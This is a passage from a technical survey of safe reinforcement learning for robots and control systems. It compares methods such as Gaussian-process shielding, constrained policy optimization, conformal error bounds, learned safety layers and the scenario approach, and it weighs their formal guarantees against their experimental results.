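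The team used β = 2 in this experiment because the theoretical value was too conservative, so the theorem does not cover the experiment as run. They say that β = 2 gives a high-probability check for each state separately, not for all states jointly. A two-sigma bound misses the true value at about 5 percent of states, and a large grid has many states where a miss could occur, although the misses are far from independent because errors at neighbouring points are similar.

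The grid also restricts the method to small systems. A hundred points per variable gives 10,000 points for the pendulum's angle and speed, but 10²⁴ for a drone with twelve state variables. The theory further assumes that the unknown dynamics stay the same. If a drone picks up a load, its old measurements no longer describe how it moves.

### Recovery with a backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) avoids the grid by checking safety only from the system's current state. The method combines a learned policy with a simple backup controller that can keep the system inside a known invariant set. Before each action, it uses Gaussian processes to predict what would happen if the system took the policy's action once and then followed the backup controller for N steps. If the predicted states stay safe and end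 in the invariant set, with a margin for uncertainty, the system takes the policy's action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

For example, suppose a robot would come within 0.30 m of a wall before the backup controller stopped it. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the margin is 3.7 standard deviations (σ). If σ is 0.05 m, the margin is 0.19 m and the robot may go ahead. If σ is 0.10 m, the margin is 0.37 m, which is more than the distance to the wall, so the backup controller takes over. At this level of risk, random sampling would need about 46,000 simulated recoveries to check each action, whereas Goodall's formula gives the margin directly.

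The formula assumes that the predicted states follow a normal distribution, and tests in the paper suggest that this is roughly true for most of the tasks. The formula also sets the margin for one limit at one moment. A recovery involves several limits over many moments, and the sum of their risks would exceed the tolerance in the theorem.

The policy trains on runs simulated with the learned model, where unsafe actions do no harm. On the real system, the risk adds up over the steps. With a risk of 10⁻⁴ per step and 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees that a run is safe with probability at least 0.90.

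In ten simulated tasks, every run was safe at the end of training, but safety greatly reduced performance in some tasks. Goodall reports an average return of 30.7 on a task where a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a set speed. A competing method that knew the exact dynamics scored 65.1. A method that only penalised violations scored 171.0, but just 81 percent of its runs were safe.

Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data for reliable error estimates. These violations are consistent with the theorem, which assumes reliable estimates from the start. That assumption leaves a serious gap for safe adaptation, because the model is most likely to be wrong just after a change.

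On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with eleven state variables, the backup controller took over at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so, but the learned policy contributed nothing. Goodall attributes this to the quality of the backup controller and the small size of its invariant set. Engineers need some knowledge of the dynamics to build both. For Hopper, Goodall derived the controller from the simulator's equations of motion.

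### Exploring from a cautious policy

A backup policy can also help to limit total cost. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old recordings. Their algorithm, SOOPER, makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the system takes the new policy's next action and then follows the cautious policy. It adds this estimate to the cost of the run so far. If the sum is below the budget, the new policy may act; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

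With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the new policy can continue if the estimate of the remaining cost is 3. If the model is less certain about what comes next, the estimate might be 5, which would exceed the budget, and the cautious policy would have to act. As data arrive, the estimates become less pessimistic and the new policy can continue in more situations.

SOOPER trains the new policy in a learned simulation that ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The new policy then receives a reward equal to a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from there. The new policy therefore scores highest by outperforming the cautious policy without triggering it. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect useful data.

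The theorem limits the expected discounted cost of every episode during learning, provided the learned model's error bounds are correct, which they are with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the limit applies only to the expected cost, the actual cost of an episode can still exceed it.

The algorithm makes its cost estimate pessimistic by adding the model's uncertainty multiplied by a weight. In the proof, this weight is almost 6,000 for a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and costs of at most 1 per step. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the estimated cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. The implemented version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, so its safety in practice depends on how well that disagreement reflects the true error.

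The experimental evidence is better than for most methods of this kind because it includes a physical robot. Wendl and colleagues trained a policy for a small remote-controlled race car in a simulator and then continued training on the car itself, which had to reach a point behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the measured cost stayed within its limit throughout, and the final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the original one. SOOPER also kept to the cost limit in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those of the initial training. In all these tasks, the system can be reset after each episode, and Wendl's team lists learning without resets as an open problem.

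### Error bounds from extra test runs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets error bounds without a kernel or smoothness constants. Suppose engineers have fitted a model and finished training a policy. They run the policy another 99 times and record the model's largest prediction error in each run. The 90th smallest of these errors is, say, 7 cm. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so there is at least a 90 percent chance that it is no larger than 7 cm. The engineers can draw a band extending 7 cm around the predicted path and check whether it touches anything dangerous.

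The argument requires only that the 100 runs be exchangeable, meaning that any other order would have been equally likely. It works for any model, although a poor model produces a wide band. The 90 percent coverage is an average over all starting states, so coverage could be near 100 percent for most states and far lower for the few beside an obstacle.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, apply this idea to neural-network policies with an algorithm called ReCORS. It computes a band for each step and checks whether any state inside is unsafe. If N random starting states include V that pass this check, their theorem gives a safe run a probability of at least

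(V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ),

where α is the share of runs that the bands may miss. The experiments used 1,000 runs to set the bands and 2,000 starting states for the check, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all 2,000 passed, the result would be only 0.97 · 0.90 · 0.95, or about 0.83.

If all 1,000 runs used to set the bands were safe, that alone could support a stronger claim, suggesting with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.3 percent of runs fail. But the bands let engineers check a new obstacle without more test runs, as long as the policy doesn't react to it. ReCORS also uses the width of the bands during training to steer the policy towards behaviour that is easier to verify.

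The theorem assumes that the bands cover 90 percent of runs from every starting state, which is more than conformal prediction guarantees. The difference matters little when almost every starting state passes. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α requires coverage only on average, and it lowers the figure above by less than 0.01.

Longer runs need more data. One way to cover a whole run is to divide the 10 percent among its steps. With 50 steps, each gets 0.2 percent, and the band has to be as wide as the second-largest of 1,000 errors. Beyond 100 steps, 1,000 runs are too few to set any band. Ma and colleagues also tried weighting the steps differently, but the results were almost the same in most cases.

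In a simulated cart-pole task, ReCORS gave high-probability guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the five competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In two drone tasks, some competing methods matched its guarantees because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

### When a new policy changes the data

Exchangeability fails when the policy changes. Suppose the 99 test runs came from a robot that moved slowly, and further training makes it move faster. The model was trained on few fast movements, so its errors grow, and the 7 cm band may now miss half the runs. This doesn't show up in the calculation, which uses only the old errors. A change in the robot's load or in the floor has the same effect.

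ReCORS sets its final bands with new runs of the finished policy, which restores the guarantee for that policy. But it trains the model first on random actions and then on runs of the current, unproven policy, so the guarantee does not cover the system during training. Each later update also requires new test runs.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, adjust the error margin while the robot learns. They use adaptive conformal prediction, which changes the permitted miss rate α after every step:

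new α = α + r · (target − miss),

where r is a small learning rate and "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and r = 0.05, one miss lowers α from 0.10 to 0.055, which widens the margin. A step without a miss raises it from 0.10 to only 0.105. Over a long period, these changes can balance only if about one step in ten is a miss.

This holds even if the policy keeps changing, but only as a long-run average. The misses may cluster just after a change, when the robot most needs an accurate margin. The theorem by Zhou and colleagues assumes the 90 percent probability holds at each step, which the adjustment rule alone does not ensure.

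### Learning how strongly an action acts

Zhou's group uses the margin in a barrier condition. In the earlier example of a robot 1.0 m from a wall, a 3 cm margin raises the minimum distance allowed after the next step from 0.80 m to 0.83 m, which lowers the robot's maximum approach speed from 2 m/s to 1.7 m/s.

The learned model is control-affine, meaning that the action enters it linearly, so the filter can still find the closest safe action quickly. Earlier methods often assumed that the effect of the action was known and learned only an error that depended on the state. This can fail when a drone picks up an unknown load. If a 1 kg drone picks up 0.5 kg, each newton of thrust accelerates it by only 0.67 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². The old model is then off by 2 m/s² at 6 newtons and by 5 m/s² at 15 newtons, so no correction based on the drone's state alone can be right for both. Zhou's team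 learned both the error that depends on the state and the error in the action's effect, and tested the method on a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated drone.

Learning such a model while the policy is also learning can be unstable. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model beforehand on recorded data. The model averages several neural networks that each predict the next state and the amount of noise. During later training on the real task, a filter changes each action as little as possible to meet a barrier condition with a margin for the predicted noise. A separate network learns to anticipate these corrections, so the filter needs to correct less.

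When no action meets the condition, CAPSULE relaxes it by an amount ε and adds a penalty for doing so. If the barrier function is allowed to fall by up to 20 percent per step and ε is 2 cm at every step, the robot can end up 10 cm past the boundary. The penalty discourages larger values of ε but does not rule them out.

The margin has weaknesses too. It uses the average noise the networks predict but leaves out how much they disagree, which is the usual sign that a state is unfamiliar. The published formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state. This is cautious when a smaller value means more danger, as with a wall on the left, but it makes the robot appear further from a wall on the right than predicted. On standard simulated tasks, Narava and colleagues report returns similar to those of other methods with far fewer violations. This is evidence that the filter helps, but it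 did not prevent every violation.

### What each method still needs in advance

All six methods learn the dynamics or part of them, but each also relies on knowledge that the learning does not provide.

| Method | Controller or function needed | Other knowledge or data needed | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Policy that is safe near the target; Lyapunov function | Rough physics model; smoothness constants; limit on the model error | Every step of learning, with high probability |
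| Goodall | Backup controller with its invariant set | Smooth dynamics; noise level; limits on disturbances | A run of fixed length, once the error estimates are reliable |
| Wendl and colleagues | Cautious policy that keeps to the cost limit | Smoothness constants; limit on the complexity of the dynamics | Expected cost of each episode |
| Ma and colleagues | None | Description of unsafe states; new test runs of the finished policy | A run of fixed length after training |
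| Zhou and colleagues | Barrier function | Rough physics model; linear effect of the action | Each step, if the margin covers that step's error |
| Narava and colleagues | Barrier function | Recorded data from a wide range of states; linear effect of the action | States inside a relaxed boundary, if the model's margin is right |

The smoothness constants are hard to confirm. Recordings show the steepest change so far, but the true limit may be higher. For example, recordings of a car on dry roads don't show how abruptly its behaviour changes on ice.

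Starting policies and recorded data raise a similar problem. A cautious policy from a simulator is safe on the real machine only if the engineers have allowed for the difference between the simulator and the machine. Recorded data help a filter near the edge of the safe region only if a person or an earlier controller has already taken the risk of operating the system there.

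## What can be done with a measure of harm but no model?

Engineers without a model cannot predict where an action leads, but they may still be able to measure harm, for example with a sensor that detects when a robot arm tips a full cup. They cannot rule out an accident in advance, so most methods that start from such a measurement limit how much harm occurs on average.

### Limiting damage by limiting force

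In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017), Held, McCarthy and colleagues studied a robot arm controller that learns a task in a simulator and then adapts to an arm with different weight and friction. The controller will make mistakes while it adapts, so their method caps the motors' torque (turning force) to keep early mistakes gentle, and raises the cap as mistakes become rarer.

Engineers first define an unsafe state by a measurable quantity, such as the tilt of the cup. The method assumes that damage can occur only in an unsafe state. Let p be the unsafety rate, which is the share of time steps the robot spends in unsafe states, and let d_max be the most damage it can do in one step. Safe steps add no damage and unsafe steps add at most d_max, so

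E[damage] ≤ p · d_max.

The paper then assumes that d_max is proportional to the torque limit T. With a suitable unit for damage, d_max equals T, and keeping the expected damage within a budget D_safe means keeping p · T at or below D_safe. The rule for setting the limit is therefore

T = D_safe / (predicted unsafety rate).

With a budget of 0.5 and a predicted rate of 0.25, the limit is 2 N·m. If the predicted rate rises to 0.5, the limit falls to 1 N·m.

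Before the first run, the rate p has not been measured, so the method starts with a limit T below D_safe. Even if every step is unsafe (p = 1), p · T stays within the budget.

### Anticipating the next update

The measured unsafety rate comes from the old policy under the old torque limit, and both are about to change. Held and colleagues add an allowance for each change:

predicted rate = measured rate + Δ₁ + Δ₂.

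Δ₁ accounts for the new torque limit. The policy draws each torque from a normal distribution, and any value beyond the limit is clipped to it. When the limit rises, torques that used to be clipped are applied with more force. The method makes the worst-case assumption that every torque drawn at or beyond the old limit will now lead to an unsafe state. If the old limit lies two standard deviations from the mean on either side, Δ₁ is about 0.045.

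Δ₂ covers the new policy. The training algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), keeps the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a limit δ. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If both policies are normal distributions with the same spread, δ determines how far the mean can move, and so how much the two bell curves must still overlap. The part outside the overlap is

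Δ₂ = 1 − 2Φ(−√(δ/2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For one joint and δ = 0.05, √(δ/2) is about 0.158, Φ(−0.158) is about 0.437, and Δ₂ is about 0.126. The method again assumes that all the changed actions are unsafe.

With a measured rate of 0.08, the three terms add up to about 0.25, which gives the 2 N·m limit in the example above. Without the allowances, the limit would be 6.25 N·m. Smaller updates reduce Δ₂ only slowly. Cutting δ to a fifth of its value, 0.01, still leaves Δ₂ at 0.056.

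### Tests on a simulated and a real robot

A PR2, a two-armed research robot, had to swirl a cup in a circle while holding it upright. After training it in simulation, Held and colleagues reduced the simulated arm's masses and damping by a factor of 10 to 100. The budget was 0.5. The torque limit started at 0.1 N·m and could rise by at most 5 percent per update, up to 3 N·m, so reaching the maximum takes at least 70 updates, or about an hour of simulated operation.

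The estimated damage stayed within the budget as the policy adapted. With a fixed limit of 3 N·m, it was high, especially during the first updates. Removing Δ₁, Δ₂ or both from the prediction caused the estimated damage to exceed the budget in every case. This suggests that the method needs these allowances, even though they look very pessimistic.

The real PR2 had much more friction than the simulated one, so the team started it at 1.8 N·m with a budget of 1.3. This breaks the method's starting condition, because at 1.8 N·m the robot stays within the budget only if at most 72 percent of its steps are unsafe. The estimated damage still stayed below the budget in all three runs.

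These estimates are the unsafety rate multiplied by the torque limit, so they don't measure actual damage. To measure damage directly, the team filled the cup with almonds and ran the robot for 10,000 steps, or 8.3 minutes. Over five repetitions, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the method and 18.2 without torque limits.

### Is it a learned damage model with a formal guarantee?

In their table, Anisimov and colleagues list this method as having a "learned damage model" and a formal guarantee. The first label is misleading because the robot learns how often it is unsafe, but the relation between torque and damage is assumed. The method's paper explicitly leaves studying that relation to others, although its rule would work with a different formula for damage.

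The second label is only partly right. The inequality E[damage] ≤ p · d_max is proved under the stated assumptions. But the rule needs the unsafety rate of a policy that has not run yet, so it predicts this rate from the states the previous policy visited. Suppose an update changes 1 percent of the actions, and each changed action tips the cup for ten steps. The share of unsafe steps could then rise by nearly 10 percentage points, while Δ₂ allows for a rise of only 1 point.

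Sampling error adds to the problem because each update used only five episodes of 200 steps. In some trials with other budgets, the measured damage exceeded the limit. Held and colleagues attribute this to the small batches and report that the method stayed within the limit in every experiment with larger batches. The method therefore guarantees a bound on average damage if the prediction is high enough, but the paper does not prove that it always is.

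The method also requires that weaker actions do less harm. This is reasonable for an arm holding a cup but not for a drone, which falls if its thrust is too low.

The newer method SOOPER (Wendl et al., 2026) gives a similar guarantee but needs a cautious policy to start from. Held's approach is still useful when no such policy exists but engineers can make accidents milder.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

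Many tasks have no simple control, such as a torque limit, that makes every accident milder. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) write in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that the torque method's assumptions limit where it applies. Their algorithm, CPO, needs only a cost that the agent can observe at each step.

CPO works on a constrained Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions and a limit d for each. A policy is feasible if each expected discounted cost, J_C, is at most its limit d. The goal is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. If the model is known and there are finitely many states, linear programming can solve this exactly. Without a model, the algorithm must estimate the cost of each proposed policy, preferably before running it.

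CPO makes this estimate with recordings of the current policy. They show how much each action's expected cost exceeds the policy's usual cost in the same state. This difference is the cost advantage, A_C(s,a). The update then maximises the estimated return under two conditions:

J_C(old) + E[A_C(s,a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d, and average KL divergence ≤ δ.

In the first condition, the states come from runs of the old policy and the actions from the new one. The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one for the estimate to be useful.

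Suppose falling into a hole on the dry frozen lake has a cost of 1, with no discounting. Suppose also that the example policy passes x, the cell with a hole on each side, once per run and is safe everywhere else, so it falls in 4 percent of runs. With a limit of 6 percent, CPO could raise the probability of moving left at x from 0.02 to 0.04 and lower the probability of moving down by the same amount. The KL divergence at x would be only about 0.008. An average KL limit therefore lets a dangerous action become twice as likely, and it allows even larger changes in rarely visited states, whereas a hard limit on the policy ratio bounds the change in every state.

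### Why CPO satisfies its constraint only approximately

The estimate assumes that the new policy visits each state as often as the old one did. If the agent changes its route, this is no longer true. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting error is limited:

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the cost can exceed the limit by at most 1.3. With γ = 0.99, the possible excess is 140. If costs are at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so in that case the bound excludes nothing.

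The same paper also describes an update that would keep every policy feasible, provided the first one is. The update subtracts a penalty for the worst possible estimation error from the permitted cost. When γ is close to 1, this penalty allows only very small steps, so the paper uses the trust region instead.

The implemented version of CPO further approximates the return and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters, and it estimates both from samples. Before accepting an update, it shrinks the step until the estimates meet the constraint. If no permitted step meets it, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces the cost without regard to the reward. The paper also creates a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

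### How well CPO works

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots, including a humanoid with 102 state variables, far more than the grid-based methods of the previous section can handle. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe area. CPO kept the average cost close to its limit in all the tasks. A competing method, which raises a penalty after violations and lowers it when the cost is below the limit, often overcorrected or undercorrected.

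Fixed penalties did worse. When a four-legged robot was trained on the circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high measured harm, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. With an explicit limit, engineers don't have to search for a weight between the two.

Later work found CPO less reliable. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that approximation errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that these steps may not always work well. In 2023, an independent comparison on navigation tasks found that CPO violated the constraint early in training and never became safe in the hardest task, which had eight randomly placed hazards. These results don't contradict the theorem, because an untrained policy may start far above the limit.

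CPO also does not prevent forgetting, because it limits the cost only on the task the policy is currently training on.

### From average cost to the probability of a costly run

Newer methods keep CPO's trust region but limit a different quantity. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) limits the long-run average cost per step, so that late damage counts as much as early damage. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold.

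Their algorithm, Canary, avoids counting violations directly. If only 2 percent of runs may exceed the threshold, a batch of 100 runs contains about two violations, which is too few for a stable estimate. Canary uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost across all the runs. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that the cost reaches a threshold ℓ above the mean is at most

σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

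By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of exceeding the threshold is guaranteed to be at most 0.02 if the mean cost is at least 7 standard deviations below it. With a threshold of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the mean cost may be at most 30. About two standard deviations would be enough for a normal distribution, but Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

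The table shows results from the second half of training, averaged over 30 repetitions. Each cell gives the share of runs above the cost threshold, followed by the reward. The target was a share of at most 0.02. PPO has no constraint, and CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst runs. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task, and IcyLake is a version of Frozen Lake in which some tiles add cost.

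| Task | PPO | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.694 / 1321 | 0.030 / 203 | 0.038 / 123 | 0.002 / 81 |
| PointGoal | 0.512 / 69.0 | 0.060 / 12.1 | 0.015 / 6.4 | 0.011 / 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 0.308 / 1.00 | 0.041 / 0.96 | 0.020 / 0.93 | 0.016 / 0.67 |

Canary had the fewest violations in every task, but also the lowest reward of these four methods. CPO had to limit the share of violations directly here, rather than average cost as it usually does, so the comparison shows how it performs with rare events. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the target in 87 percent of repetitions, the same as Canary, and earned more reward.

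The theory explains only part of this success. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every repetition settled outside Canary's own constraint, with typical margins of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations instead of the required 7. The share of violations still stayed low on average because Cantelli's inequality allows for much worse distributions than those that occurred. The experiments also did not discount costs, and the worst-case bound becomes infinite as the discount factor approaches 1. Tangri and Calliess add that their bound, like CPO's, leaves out errors from estimating costs with a limited number of runs.

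### A safety layer learned from recordings

A limit on average harm or the share of bad runs is unsuitable for a data centre whose temperature must never exceed a threshold. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) reject CPO for such uses and correct individual actions instead. Their safety layer works like a model-based shield, but it learns only how one safety signal, such as temperature, responds to the next action.

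The learned model is linear in the action:

next signal ≈ current signal + g(s) · a.

Here a is the list of control settings, and g(s) contains one number per setting for how strongly that setting affects the signal in state s. A small neural network learns g from recorded steps. The recordings can come from any mix of human operators and older software, because training requires only the state before each action, the action, and the state after it.

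If the predicted signal exceeds its limit C, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction back to C. When only one constraint is active, the solution is a short formula:

λ = max(0, (current signal + g · a − C) / (g · g)),
corrected action = a − λ · g.

Suppose a room is at 24°C and its limit is 25°C. One control slows the fans and the other reduces the flow of cold water, with g = (2, 1) in degrees per unit. The policy requests a = (0.8, 0.4), which would raise the temperature by 2 degrees to 26°C. Then λ = (26 − 25) / (2² + 1²) = 0.2, and the corrected action is (0.4, 0.2), which gives a predicted temperature of 25°C. The layer changes the fans more than the water because the fans affect the temperature more.

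With several constraints, the layer calculates λ for each and corrects only for the constraint with the largest λ. This may fail in a corner, where moving away from one wall does not help with the other. Dalal and colleagues had no trouble with corners in their tests, but they suggest treating the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal if a problem arises.

### What the safety layer achieved

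The experiments used two simulated tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, all in enclosed spaces. For each task, the team first recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained the model. A policy then learned the task with the safety layer on. The layer prevented every violation in ten repetitions of each task, while penalties for approaching the walls failed to prevent them all. In the spaceship tasks, only the policy with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

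The count of zero violations excludes the recording phase, when random actions could still hit the walls and end the episode. Dalal and colleagues point out that in a real plant, a conservative controller would take over before the system reached a dangerous limit. The method therefore needs either a harmless place to collect data or an existing safeguard. Compared with choosing a new random action at each step, holding one for a whole episode made the model's predictions more accurate but, unexpectedly, made the safety layer less effective.

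The layer looks only one step ahead, so it has the same weakness as the one-step check for the sled. To allow for momentum, the layer started its corrections early, keeping the ball between 0.1 and 0.9 when the actual limits were 0 and 1. Such a margin has to be larger than the system's stopping distance, which engineers cannot determine without knowing something about its dynamics.

The formula also assumes the action has enough influence on the signal. If g were (0.02, 0.01) in the data centre example and the layer had to lower the prediction by 1 degree, it would change the two controls by 40 and 20 units, which may be far more than the machinery can do. And since the model has no error margin, no theorem guarantees zero violations, which were found in experiments on four tasks.

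### Newer learned filters

The methods by Zhou and colleagues and by Narava and colleagues (both 2026), described in the previous section, still use a learned model that is linear in the action, and combine it with a barrier function and a margin for prediction error. The 2018 safety layer is simpler than either, but it gives engineers no way to tell when its predictions have become unreliable.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) address both the short horizon and the unreliable predictions in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. They class the 2018 layer among filters that need either unprotected interaction with the environment or an accurate simulator. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure. It uses the data to train several neural networks as a full dynamics model, which is uncertain where their predictions differ.

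Like the older layer, Dyna-SAuR's filter divides the possible actions in each state with a straight boundary and moves unsafe actions to the permitted side, but it learns the boundary differently, by trial and error inside the learned model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and predictable. A step into failure or an uncertain region ends the simulated run with a large penalty, so the filter learns to avoid actions that lead to failure many steps later. A second term discourages it from blocking more actions than necessary.

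The protected policy then collects real data, which improve the model and let the next filter permit more. Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that balances a pole on the way to a goal and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. In both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods. On the cart task, it failed at most once in each of the ten repetitions.

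These numbers may make the guarantee look stronger than it is. The filter's safety carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate wherever the networks agree, a condition the paper checks by experiment. On the walker, performance stopped improving early, and the paper concludes that the method does not yet extend its knowledge well in systems with many variables.

### A guide trained where violations are allowed

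Robots often learn first in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents do little harm. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses this phase to train a safe guide (SaGui) before the robot's later task is known. The guide receives a measure of harm but no task reward. It earns an artificial reward for moving as far as possible at each step, so it learns to explore while keeping average harm within a limit.

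When the downstream task becomes known, a second policy, the student, learns to do it. The guide does not change. It takes control after an unsafe event and gives the student an example to imitate.

In the more successful version, the student acts at the start of each episode. After the first step with a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. This reduces further harm but cannot prevent the first violation. The safety requirement is again a limit on the average cost per episode, which allows a few unsafe steps, so this method would not suit a robot that a single collision could destroy.

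For imitation, the student's reward becomes

r + β · ln(probability of the action under the guide).

The weight β rises when the student is unsafe and falls when it is safe. Suppose the guide on the dry frozen lake moves down with probability 0.90 at x and left with probability 0.02. With β = 0.5, the student loses about 0.05 for moving down and about 1.96 for moving left. As the student becomes safer, β falls towards zero and the student can deviate from the guide to earn more reward.

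Yang and colleagues prove that a guide whose expected cost stays within the source task's limit will also stay within the downstream task's limit, provided that both tasks have the same actions and the downstream limit is at least as high. The guide may ignore information, such as the position of the goal, only if that information has no effect on future costs. The theorem does not cover the student or the combination of student and guide.

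SaGui and the torque method differ less in their formal guarantees than the table by Anisimov and colleagues suggests. The table lists a "Yes" for the torque method and a "No" for SaGui. The "No" is fair for SaGui's student, but SaGui has a proof for its guide, and the torque method depends on a predicted rate that could be too low.

### How the guide performed

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal and avoid hazards. They used three layouts of increasing difficulty and repeated each experiment ten times. Only SaGui and one competitor, EGPO, were safe throughout training on the downstream task. EGPO had the advantage of an expert policy trained on that same task, but its final policy was unsafe without the expert, whereas SaGui's student was safe on its own.

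The team also pretrained CPO and another algorithm on the task without goals, then continued training them on the downstream task. Starting from a safe policy did not make the new training safer, and may have made learning harder. This is the most important result for safe adaptation, because it means that a safe starting policy is not enough if nothing keeps the later updates safe.

SaGui needed both the guide and the student to collect data. When only the guide acted, the robot was safe, but the student did not learn a safe and effective policy. When only the student acted, it eventually became safe but violated the limit early in training. A version that gradually shifted control from the guide to the student on a fixed schedule also failed to stay safe in the two harder layouts.

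These experiments don't count violations during the guide's own training, because the method assumes those violations are harmless. The experiments also keep the safety-related dynamics the same in both tasks. SaGui is therefore suited to a robot that gets a new job in a familiar environment. If a drone has to carry a heavy load for the first time, a guide trained without the load may be unsafe, and the theorem no longer applies.

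SOOPER (2026) also lets a cautious policy take over from a new one, but it hands over control before the expected cost exceeds the budget, whereas SaGui does so only after the first violation. SOOPER's theorem covers episodes in which both policies act, which SaGui's does not. However, unlike SaGui, SOOPER needs a learned dynamics model.

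## What can be guaranteed from a trusted policy and recorded runs?

With a measure of harm, engineers can mostly guarantee limits on average harm. If they already have a working policy, they can often prove more, because they can run it many times and use the number of failures to bound the probability that a run violates the safety requirement. This doesn't require a model of the environment. It is harder to extend the bound to an adapted policy that has not run yet.

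### The scenario approach

The scenario approach, from optimisation and control theory, treats each recorded run as a random draw from all possible runs. If a policy's violation probability were above e, its chance of completing N independent runs without a violation would be below (1 − e)ᴺ. When a policy does complete N such runs, engineers can therefore claim with confidence 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ that its violation probability is at most e.

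For e = 0.01, this gives the earlier figure of about 300 clean runs at 95 percent confidence. If the chance of a wrong claim may be only 1 in 10 million, the engineers need

N = ln(10⁻⁷) / ln(0.99) ≈ 1,604

clean runs. Confidence is cheap, since about five times as many runs make a wrong claim 500,000 times less likely. A smaller e is expensive. Lowering it to 0.001 at the same confidence takes about 16,100 clean runs.

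The method still works if some runs fail. With k violations, the chance of a wrong claim is the probability of seeing k or fewer violations when the true rate is e:

β = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N,i) · eⁱ · (1 − e)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. One violation in the 1,604 runs raises the bound from 0.010 to about 0.012. To get back to 0.010 with one violation, the engineers would need about 1,900 runs in total.

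The engineers only need to know whether each finished run was safe. However, all the runs must come from the same policy, environment and distribution of starting states, so a guarantee based on them does not directly apply to a retrained policy.

### From the tested policy to a new one

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, carry the bound over by limiting the policy ratio. The probability of any particular run is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. A new policy changes only the action probabilities. If none of them is more than a times its value under the base policy, a run of T steps is at most aᵀ times as probable as before. This is true of every violating run, so it is also true of their total probability, and the new bound is

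e_task = e_base · aᵀ.

The unknown transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel out, so the argument needs no model. The bound is also available before the new policy exists. CPO's trust region could not support this argument, because it limits only the average difference between two policies.

The formula can greatly overstate the risk. The example policy on the dry frozen lake falls at x in 4 percent of runs. With a ratio limit of 1.1 and runs of at most six moves, the formula gives a risk of 0.04 · 1.1⁶, or about 0.071. But only the move at x is risky, and the limit lets that risk rise to at most 0.044. Cloete and colleagues explain that the formula counts more total probability than can exist. Action probabilities must add up to 1, so no policy can raise all of them by 10 percent, and the error compounds at every step.

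The limit can also rule out safer behaviour. An agent that always went down at x would never fall there, but the base policy goes down with probability 0.90, so the ratio would be 1/0.90, about 1.11, which is over the limit.

### Restricting each action distribution

For robots with continuous controls, SPoRt assumes that both policies draw each control setting from its own normal distribution. The policy ratio then compares the heights of two bell curves. If the new curve is as wide as the old one but has a different mean, the ratio grows without limit in one of the tails. The new curve therefore has to be narrower. For one control, the largest ratio is

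(σ_base / σ_new) · exp((μ_new − μ_base)² / (2(σ_base² − σ_new²))),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. With several controls, these factors multiply, and their product must not exceed a.

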